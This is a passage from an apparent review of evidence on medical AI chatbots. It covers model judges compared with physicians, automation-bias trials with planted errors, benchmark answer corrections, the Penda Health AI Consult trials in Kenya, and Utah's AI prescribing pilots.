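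| Judge and resident | 0.745 | 0.471 |
| Specialist and resident | 0.664 | 0.572 |

The judge agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other on accuracy, but less on completeness. Collaco and colleagues describe a similar split in a 2026 study by Williams and others, in which the best judge matched clinicians on only four of eleven criteria when grading answers to community health workers' questions. *AI Consilium* (2026) concludes that researchers should check a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. An overall agreement figure could hide that a judge reliable on facts is unreliable on omissions.

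Model judges also rarely abstain. Philipp and colleagues gave every rater that option. On the hardest questions, the typical physician abstained on 13.7% of the answers, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini never abstained on any question. A hospital can't rely on such judges to pass difficult cases to a person.

On some questions, comparing a model judge with physicians can't settle whether the judge is good. *MeditronFO* tested a judge on 576 pairs of answers for which all the clinicians had preferred the same one or called them equal. Its overall preferences matched theirs with a kappa of 0.583. On which answer was safer, the kappa was only 0.311, but the clinicians' agreement with one another on safety was about as low, at 0.306. The judge may therefore be poor at assessing safety, or it may be as good as a typical clinician. In a small audit of training data, the same paper tested judges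 against errors that a clinician had already identified, and the judges found three of six factual errors and one of four invented claims.

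## Whether physicians' trust follows the quality of the answer

Overlooking an error in a chatbot's answer inflates the chatbot's score in a rating study, and at work it may lead a physician to give a patient the wrong treatment. Surveys measure how much physicians say they trust AI, but only experiments that include both good and bad answers can show whether physicians tell the two apart.

### What physicians say about AI

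The American Medical Association (AMA) has surveyed American physicians about AI, which it calls "augmented intelligence," since 2023. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,692 physicians who answered between January 15 and February 2, 2026. The AMA describes participation as voluntary but doesn't explain how it recruited the physicians, so those interested in AI may be over-represented.

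The AMA press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. That 81% includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, while 72% named at least one use. The 2023 questionnaire had no "unsure" option, so 72% is the fairer figure to compare with 38%, and by that measure the share slightly less than doubled.

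The survey didn't ask specifically about chatbots. The closest category is summaries of medical research and standards of care, which 39% of physicians used in 2026, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%. Physicians may not separate these two uses strictly, because a doctor who asks a chatbot which antibiotic to prescribe could count it as looking up a standard of care. In the JAMA study of OpenEvidence, more than half of the queries were about clinical decisions. Borgohain and Mariathas cite another survey, of more than 1,000 physicians, in which 45% used OpenEvidence for clinical questions, 15.6% used ChatGPT and 3% used Claude. They don't describe how respondents were recruited.

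In the AMA survey, about 76% of physicians saw an advantage in AI for their patients' care, and they expected the greatest benefits in efficiency and diagnostic ability. Most of their fears were not about wrong answers. Patient privacy was the only area where more of them expected harm than help. About 70% were concerned that students and residents would lose skills, but only 28% had the same concern about themselves.

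When asked what would help them adopt an AI tool, 88% of the physicians surveyed rated validation by a trusted body as important, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy. Recommendations from colleagues mattered much less. The physicians were describing their attitudes to AI in general rather than judging particular answers, so the survey can't show whether their trust rises and falls with the quality of an answer.

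General doubts about AI don't necessarily make physicians discount its advice. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news report from October, describes a randomized study of internal medicine faculty. They rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from. This suggests that they didn't penalize advice for coming from a machine, but it doesn't establish that their trust matched the quality of the advice, because doctors who accepted good and bad advice equally often could produce the same result.

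### Two ways for trust to fail

A physician can follow a wrong answer or ignore a right one, and an average accuracy score doesn't distinguish these failures.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues separated them in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They invited physicians working in dermatology by email, and 46 from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the physician chose an answer, saw the choice of a chatbot called CORA with passages from its sources, and then could change the answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published figures imply this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

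| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

When physicians were initially wrong and CORA was right (second row), they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time and stayed wrong in the other 61 decisions. When they were initially right and CORA was wrong (third row), they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up in the other 17 decisions.

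These physicians got 61 decisions wrong by ignoring CORA's right answers and 17 by following its wrong ones. If they had copied CORA every time, they would have been right in 644 decisions, or 87.5%. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's when the two differed, they would have reached 94.0%. They scored below both figures, but better than they had alone.

The study has no comparison group, and everyone answered twice, so some of the improvement may come from thinking about the question again. The figure for resistance to wrong advice is the least certain, because it comes from only 48 decisions and has a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 78%.

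### Right answers that physicians don't use

The best-known sign that physicians neglect chatbot advice comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial that randomly assigned physicians to work with GPT-4 and their usual resources, or with the usual resources alone. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 participants were 26 attending physicians and 24 residents in family, internal and emergency medicine. Each had an hour for up to six written cases. A rubric gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

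The physicians' median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Access to GPT-4 therefore barely helped them, even though GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

This is indirect evidence that physicians ignored good advice, because the trial compared scores and did not track what each physician did with each suggestion. Some physicians may have typed in less of the case than the researchers did when they tested GPT-4 alone, and so received worse answers.

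Physicians gained more in a second trial by Goh's team, which tested decisions about treatment and further care. The trial gave 92 physicians cases based on real patients and revealed information in stages, as in practice. *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), an announcement from the hospital where some of the researchers work, reports that physicians with the chatbot performed better and made safer decisions. They also spent longer on each case, so part of the gain may come from extra thought prompted by the chatbot. According to *AI Consilium*, the physicians with GPT-4 still did no better than GPT-4 alone.

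The order in which physicians and the AI gave their opinions made no significant difference in a 2026 trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, which Bihorac (2026) describes in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. The trial gave written cases to 70 American physicians, who averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first. Physicians did better with the AI in either order than with conventional resources, but again the teams were not clearly better than the model alone.

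The AI's answers depended on whether it or the physician answered first. In an analysis of 58 exchanges, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. A chatbot's agreement with a diagnosis it has already seen is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the chatbot may be repeating the suggestion. This could produce unjustified trust even in a physician who always forms an opinion first.

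### Wrong answers that physicians follow

Researchers have few chances to see physicians follow bad advice when a chatbot is usually right, so Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted errors in its answers. Their trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

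In one case that Bihorac describes, a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that grew worse through the day. Her blood contained antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the link between nerves and muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test that did not appear in the case. A physician who compared the recommendation with the case could have noticed the discrepancy.

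These were the results:

| Measure | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Right leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the unadjusted figures imply that physicians with bad advice found the right leading diagnosis in about 62% of those cases, compared with about 90% for the other physicians. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger than the averages suggest.

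No group worked without AI, so some of the physicians who got a case wrong might have missed it anyway. The gap between the groups therefore combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of the right advice that the other group had. Everyone also took the course, so, as Bihorac points out, the trial can't show how much it helped. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, nonetheless reads the trial as evidence that training made no difference. The trial does show that physicians were still quite vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of training.

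An earlier American study comes closer to measuring automation bias because it also measured clinicians' accuracy without AI. As Bihorac summarizes it, 457 clinicians in 13 states judged cases of acute respiratory failure in 2023 with predictions from an image-reading AI, not a chatbot. When the predictions were systematically biased, the clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 points below the baseline without AI. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to restore their accuracy.

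Feedback from patients' outcomes may not correct misplaced trust either. Хусаинов (2026), in *Врачи продолжали доверять ошибочным подсказкам искусственного интеллекта вопреки данным о выздоровлении*, a Russian-language news report, describes two online experiments in which 223 physicians imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI labeled each fictional patient as more or less sensitive to the drug, and after each decision the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following the AI's wrong labels even though the recoveries contradicted them. In one of the experiments, participants failed to notice that the drug had no effect. Feedback is much weaker in real practice, where a doctor may not hear for months how a patient fared.

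Physicians also miss errors when their only task is to read. Ashoo reports a 2026 study of simulated encounters in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in GPT-4o's medical information. About 13% of the clinicians found none. They were no better at finding errors when more was at stake for the patient. The dermatologists resisted far more of CORA's wrong answers, 64.6%, but their task was different. They had already committed to a right answer and could see that CORA's conflicted with it, a cue that a reader with no prior answer lacks.

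### Warnings and explanations

Qazi's team also tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average of judgments by three models from different families.

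Physicians with these aids scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two aids together, so it can't show which one worked. The traffic light is the more likely cause because it differs between right and wrong recommendations, while a benchmark score is the same for every case. The trial may overstate the traffic light's benefit because the errors were planted. Other models can often detect a mistake that a researcher inserted, but they might give a green light to an error that chatbots commonly make.

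A chatbot's explanation could serve as another warning, if physicians can tell sound reasoning from bad. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases, with scans and a short text, and typed the diagnosis without seeing any options. The researchers assigned the radiologists at random to work unaided or with one of three forms of advice from GPT-4. They left GPT-4's own mistakes in place. This table gives the share of cases in which the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's leading one, with ranges because the researchers counted sound and faulty explanations separately:

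| Form of advice | Match when GPT-4 was right | Match when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the chatbot's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points above the unaided group. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses gained only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list seems complete, so radiologists choose from it instead of considering other diagnoses. That would be a serious drawback, because doctors normally work with such lists.

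Part of the difference comes from the advice itself. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave one diagnosis and 65% when it gave a ranked list. The "wrong" column therefore depends on only four to seven cases per format, and the cases differ between formats. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this also removes the cases where the format mattered most. A radiologist can also reach the same wrong diagnosis alone, so a match doesn't prove that they relied on GPT-4.

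The radiologists found the three forms of advice about equally helpful, although one form improved their accuracy much more than another. Their stated trust would have been a poor guide for a hospital choosing among the three.

Sources have a more mixed effect than reasoning. In the CORA study, physicians who had been wrong adopted the chatbot's right answer 76.9% of the time when they thought a cited passage supported it, and 34.0% when they thought none did. Citations should help in this way, but physicians also resisted a wrong answer less when a passage seemed to support it, and gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 such decisions. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug and still not establish the claim. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the physicians who found a passage convincing may already have been less sure of their answers.

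### How error rates and vigilance combine

The effect of a chatbot on a physician depends on four quantities: the physician's accuracy alone (p), the chatbot's error rate (e), the share of right advice that a mistaken physician adopts (a), and the share of wrong advice that a physician with the right answer resists (c). Assume that the physician's mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, and that a physician never drops a right answer when the chatbot agrees with it. Then:

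final accuracy = (1 − e) × [p + (1 − p) × a] + e × p × c

Suppose a physician is right 70% of the time alone and, like the dermatologists, adopts correct advice and resists wrong advice about 65% of the time. The chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. On those 80, the physician alone would get 56 right and would adopt the chatbot's answer on 65% of the other 24, or about 16, for a total of 72. On the 20 the chatbot gets wrong, the physician alone would get 14 right and would keep 65% of those answers, or about 9. The physician's accuracy with the chatbot would therefore be about 81%.

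The next table changes the chatbot's error rate and the share of errors the physician catches:

| Chatbot's error rate | Catches 25% | Catches 65% | Catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| 10% | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| 20% | 75% | 81% | 84% |
| 40% | 61% | 72% | 79% |

When a chatbot errs on 5% of questions, a careless physician who catches a quarter of its errors is only two points behind a vigilant one who catches 65%. When it errs on 40%, the careless physician does worse than with no chatbot. The chatbot stops helping the careless physician at an error rate of about 27%, and the vigilant one at about 44%.

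Physicians' average score with a good chatbot is therefore very weak evidence of whether they check its answers. Trials with planted errors are a better test, but they exaggerate how much accuracy physicians would lose in everyday use. In Qazi's first trial, half of the cases came with bad advice. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 29 points on the cases it affects, a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time would lower the average by about 1.5 points, though some patients would still receive a wrong diagnosis because of the chatbot.

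The formula slightly overestimates accuracy. With the CORA study's figures it predicts 84.1%, but the physicians reached 82.6%, a gap of about 11 decisions. Six of these were right answers that physicians dropped even though CORA agreed with them, which the formula assumes never happens. The other five or so arise because people and chatbots tend to get some of the same questions wrong, which makes a chatbot less helpful where physicians need it. CORA was wrong on about 20% of the questions that physicians had missed and 9% of those they had answered correctly.

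### Specialists and physicians outside their field

Clinicians often ask chatbots about subjects outside their own specialty, so it matters whether specialists catch more errors than other physicians. No randomized trial of a chatbot appears to have answered this directly. Doing so would require showing both groups the same wrong answers and comparing how many each rejected.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

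| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were good, so a study without planted errors would have missed the difference between them. Experience helped readers resist bad advice, but even the most experienced got more than half of the mammograms that came with it wrong. All the participants were radiologists, so the study compares levels of experience within one specialty. It also tested a simulated rating tool that gave no written argument.

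Studies comparing chatbots' effects on specialists and other physicians measure who benefits, not whether their trust follows the quality of the answer. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians with rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased output sharply reduced the gains, and adding step-by-step reasoning did not restore them. This is a reason for caution about the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, in which step-by-step reasoning helped subspecialists on cases in their field and seemed to help general radiologists too. The two groups in that trial overlapped and the researchers scored them on different cases, so it can't show which group was better at spotting GPT-4's errors.

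Physicians rely on AI more when the subject is less familiar. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), physicians planned care for written cases and could revise their plans after reading an AI's recommendations. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of familiar primary care cases but in only 7.5% of specialist cases. On the specialist cases, their agreement with guidelines doubled, from 30.2% to 60.4%, and they made few inappropriate additions. Some of the increase reflects the scoring, because unaided physicians lost points mainly for leaving out tests, treatments and safety checks, all of which an AI can easily list.

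Relying more on the AI in an unfamiliar field makes sense if its advice is good, because the physician has more to gain. Suppose a physician working outside her field is right 40% of the time alone. When she is wrong and the chatbot is right, she adopts its answer 65% of the time. When she is right and the chatbot is wrong, she keeps her own answer a quarter of the time. A chatbot that is wrong on 20% of questions would raise her accuracy to about 65%, a gain of 25 points, compared with 11 for the specialist in the earlier example. But of the 20 questions in every 100 that the chatbot gets wrong, she would get only two right, compared with the specialist's nine, so she would provide very little check on its errors.

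Experience may also affect which answers physicians like. Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026), in *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, asked ten psychiatrists to compare answers about the antidepressant escitalopram without knowing which chatbot had written them. They preferred ChatGPT's short replies to a specialized chatbot's longer ones 57.6% of the time. They judged ChatGPT's replies accurate more often (78.9% against 71.6%) but complete less often (56.3% against 70.3%). The four early-career psychiatrists chose ChatGPT 71.7% of the time, while the more experienced ones had no clear preference. With so few raters, one or two people's tastes could explain the difference between the two groups.

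To settle the question, a trial would need specialists and physicians from other fields to answer each case before seeing the chatbot's reply. The wrong replies should contain mistakes that current chatbots make, such as an omission or a guideline applied to the wrong patient.

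## Whether expert feedback should shape evaluation and deployment

Physicians overlook some of a chatbot's errors and disagree with one another about others, so it isn't obvious how much weight their judgments deserve. Few people would ignore them altogether. The dispute is over whether physicians' feedback should decide the following matters or only inform them:

- which reference answers are right
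- which subjects a question set covers
- how testers score an answer
- what a model learns in training
- when clinicians or patients may use a tool, and how closely physicians watch it

Even good evidence that clinicians judge one aspect of a chatbot well may not show that they judge other aspects well. A physician who reliably spots a wrong dose, for example, may be a poor judge of whether the chatbot makes patients healthier.

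### Correcting reference answers

Medical scores are a good place to test corrections because most calculations have one right answer. In MedCalc-Bench, a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a score, such as CURB-65, which estimates the severity of pneumonia. For the reference answers, GPT-4 extracted the facts from the notes and a program did the arithmetic.

*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* describes an audit of the 1,047 test questions in three steps:

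1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, checked each reference answer five times. The researchers flagged an answer if at least four of the five checks found a clinically important error. This flagged 279 answers, or 26.6%.
2. The same model calculated each score again without seeing the original answer. It gave consistent results on 887 questions, and 286 of these conflicted with the originals.
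3. Three physicians on the research team calculated the scores for 50 questions on which the old and new answers differed most. One physician worked on each question, in most cases without seeing either answer.

The physician's result matched the original answer on 10 of the 50 questions and matched Gemini's answer on 37. Some errors in the original answers were basic. GPT-4 seems to have confused hemoglobin with albumin in one set of notes, and the program counted one part of a coma score twice.

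A language model flagged the 279 answers. A physician checked seven of them, all in his own field, and agreed that each was wrong. In total, physicians examined at most 57 of the 1,047 questions. Without their review, the audit would have shown only that one model disagreed with another. Their review also showed that Gemini's replacement answers were wrong about a quarter of the time on the most disputed questions.

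The physicians reviewed only the questions that GPT-4 and Gemini answered differently, so they could not find mistakes the models shared. Checking a random sample of the 600 or so questions on which the models agreed would have helped to find those mistakes.

Leading models of early 2026 scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected answers than against the originals. Part of that gain may be circular, since models are likely to agree with an answer that another model gives consistently.

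### Training on corrected answers

The researchers also trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 4,593 questions. They trained both the same way, except that they rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching Gemini's recalculated ones.

| Test | Trained on original answers | Trained on recalculated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions with physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
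| 887 questions with recalculated answers | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies scored 28% on the physicians' questions before training. The 13.5-point gap afterwards amounts to about seven questions, and the researchers chose the test questions because the two sets of answers differed most on them. The published confidence interval for the gap, 10.6 to 16.6 points, is too narrow for such a small test. The second row favors the copy trained on Gemini's answers, because Gemini also supplied the answers for the test. On three related question sets, including MedQA, the advantage was about one point.

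The experiment is good evidence that wrong reference answers can harm a model trained on them, but it is not evidence that physicians' feedback improves training, because physicians wrote none of the training answers. They only provided an independent test.

Training a model on physicians' preferences is also riskier than training it on a calculated score. Physicians tend to favor longer answers, so a model rewarded for answers they prefer would probably learn to write more, whether or not the extra text was useful.

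### Choosing subjects and setting alerts

For a long time, developers rarely asked clinicians what to test. In *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care*, Kell, Roberts and colleagues (2024) reviewed 79 systems described in papers up to February 2023, including the paper that introduced PubMedQA. Only seven of the papers reported an evaluation by users. The reviewers judged that 85% of the systems had a high risk of bias, mainly because their questions were unrealistically simple or covered too few of clinicians' needs. Most of the questions were hypothetical and not written by health professionals. None of the systems gave users a measure of confidence in its answers.

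The review predates nearly all of today's chatbots, so its count of seven is out of date. Logs of clinicians' queries have since become a better guide than expert opinion to which subjects come up most. Experts are more useful for finding failures that don't show up in the logs, such as a chatbot overlooking a pregnancy in the women's health study.

Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, used clinicians' feedback to decide when an AI tool should interrupt them. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. The tool, AI Consult, runs in the background of the patient's electronic record. GPT-4o reads the notes as the clinician writes them and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A clinician can ignore a yellow signal but must acknowledge a red one before continuing.

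*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda set these thresholds. Early versions gave too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so the team made that rule more lenient. A missing temperature or blood pressure still triggered a red alert. Clinicians also objected when the tool asked for tests that the clinics didn't have. About 13% of their ratings were "thumbs down" in the first two weeks and 4% to 7% in later weeks. But clinicians rated only one response in eight, so some who disliked the tool may have stopped rating it.

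Independent physicians then rated the quality of care in a sample of visits. Their ratings show whether the colors meant anything:

| Final signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The signals followed the physicians' judgments of diagnosis and treatment well, but not their judgments of which tests to order. Still, the physicians judged that about a third of the treatment plans the tool marked green contained an error, so a clinician who took green to mean "correct" would trust the tool too much.

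### Fewer errors in Kenya, but no clear gain for patients

In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to measure its effect. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated notes from 5,666 of the visits. From March, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool, those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it.

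These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues estimate that clinicians would have to use the tool in about 14 visits to prevent one treatment error, which implies that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. Either care at the clinics was often poor, or the physicians applied a strict standard, or both.

When Penda phoned patients about a week after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

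The tool's benefit depended on how managers introduced it. In the first month, red alerts went unresolved almost as often among clinicians who could see them as in the other group, where they were hidden. Treatment errors were only 4% lower in the group with the tool that month, which could be chance. Penda then sped up the software, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other.

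The physicians rated only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones (about 600 characters against 490 by the end), so some of the improvement may be in the record and not in the care. GPT-4.1's ratings of the same kind of notes showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this gap could arise because a model also checks the notes during the visit, so clinicians learn to write notes that a model rates highly. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyze it and selected the physicians.

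In a separate 2025 trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was patients' health, measured as treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had no part in the design or analysis, though it had given Penda computing credits for the tool.

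| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital stay | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool in the raw figures. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment could change the result this much because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the group with the tool and 24 in the other. A modest benefit is plausible, but the trial did not establish one.

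Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits still preferred notes by clinicians who had the tool. With the tool, the odds that experts judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Expert ratings and patients' outcomes therefore led to different conclusions about the tool. The two main possible explanations are that the tool improved the notes more than the care, and that it improved care in ways a trial of this size could not detect, since most patients with minor illnesses recover anyway.

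The size of the trial needed can be estimated with a standard formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

patients per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per group. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so the researchers multiplied their sample size by 1.5. The same adjustment here gives about 32,000 patients in all, more than three times as many as they enrolled. They had optimistically planned for a fall from 2% to 1%.

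The 14-day limit could also hide benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard an abnormal heart sound in an infant and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have missed it without AI Consult. One case can't show how often this happens, but a child sent home with such a defect might well have seemed fine two weeks later.

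An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found 91.8% safe and appropriate and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these involved advice that the panel considered safe, so the more common failure was neglecting good advice. Unlike Penda in the earlier study, Agweyu and colleagues gave clinicians no incentives to follow the alerts, which may have reduced the effect on patients.

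### Utah's acne prescriptions

A clinician made every decision in Kenya, but a pilot in Utah uses physicians' feedback to decide when a system may prescribe without a physician. Nolla Health's pilot began on October 5, 2026, and will run for a year. Adults with mild to moderate acne upload photos of their face and answer health questions, and the system chooses from a fixed list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the price starts at $4.99 a month.

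ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. The system issues prescriptions itself, and physicians review them daily afterwards. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that this stage covers about the next 500 patients.
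3. Physicians check a sample of the prescriptions every week.

Acne is a sensible place to start because a wrong cream is seldom dangerous. The design also relaxes supervision only after physicians have seen the system at work. But the first stage is too small to rule out rare mistakes. If a share r of prescriptions contains a serious error, the chance that at least one appears among n patients is:

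chance of seeing an error = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If one prescription in 200 is seriously wrong, the chance of at least one such error is 39% among 100 patients and 95% among 600. The second stage is therefore more informative, but patients may already have the wrong treatment by the time a physician notices. In the third stage, physicians who sampled 20 prescriptions a week would see such an error about once every ten weeks.

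These figures assume that the physicians recognize every error. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier cases, but agreement with a recommendation already on the screen is weak evidence. Physicians who checked MedQA agreed with one another much more after seeing the official answer. A better first stage would have each physician choose a treatment before seeing the system's choice, then compare the two.

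The reviewers are not independent either, since Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, belongs to the team of physicians that oversees the pilot. The company sends the state monthly reports on the number of patients served and their outcomes. The published plan has no comparison group, so even good results could not show whether patients do better than they would with a doctor.

An earlier Utah pilot shows that experts can also disagree about who should decide. Since January 2026, a system from Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made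 and urged the state to stop the pilot, as Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* reports. The state refused. The law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the state's view that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care."

Results from the first five months only weakly supported the state. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system generally agreed with physicians, but the sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own. The state has since begun an independent review. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to the staged design because it makes human review "episodic rather than continuous." This objection is stronger where errors are rare but severe, as they could be with blood pressure drugs, than it is for acne creams. Members of the licensing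 board helped develop the acne pilot.

### Whether clinicians can check the advice

A state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. In the ASCO AI in Oncology article, the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review before the pilot began.

Federal law exempts some software that supports clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In its guidance on clinical decision support, the FDA asks developers to explain in plain language the information and methods behind a recommendation. Software whose prescriptions reach patients before any clinician sees them would seem to fail the condition of independent review.

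The condition makes physicians' judgment the main safeguard, and the evidence that this safeguard works is mixed. Physicians may not have time to check a recommendation, and the dermatology study of CORA suggests that a cited passage can make a wrong answer more convincing. Showing the basis for advice therefore does not ensure that a clinician catches an error. A regulator could ask for more direct evidence, such as a trial that measures how many planted errors clinicians reject.

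### The case against relying on experts

Critics of expert feedback can point to disagreement among physicians. Penda's raters had video training, worked examples of every score and regular question sessions, yet when two of them judged whether the same visit contained an error, kappa was only 0.22 to 0.29. If trained physicians agree this little on whether a clinician made a mistake, a chatbot's score depends partly on which physicians judge it.

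Adding physicians to a panel doesn't remove the preferences they share, such as a preference for longer answers. Physicians can also share a mistaken belief about medicine. For example, a panel of cardiologists could reasonably have preferred an answer that recommended statins to prevent atrial fibrillation, until the STICS trial found no benefit.

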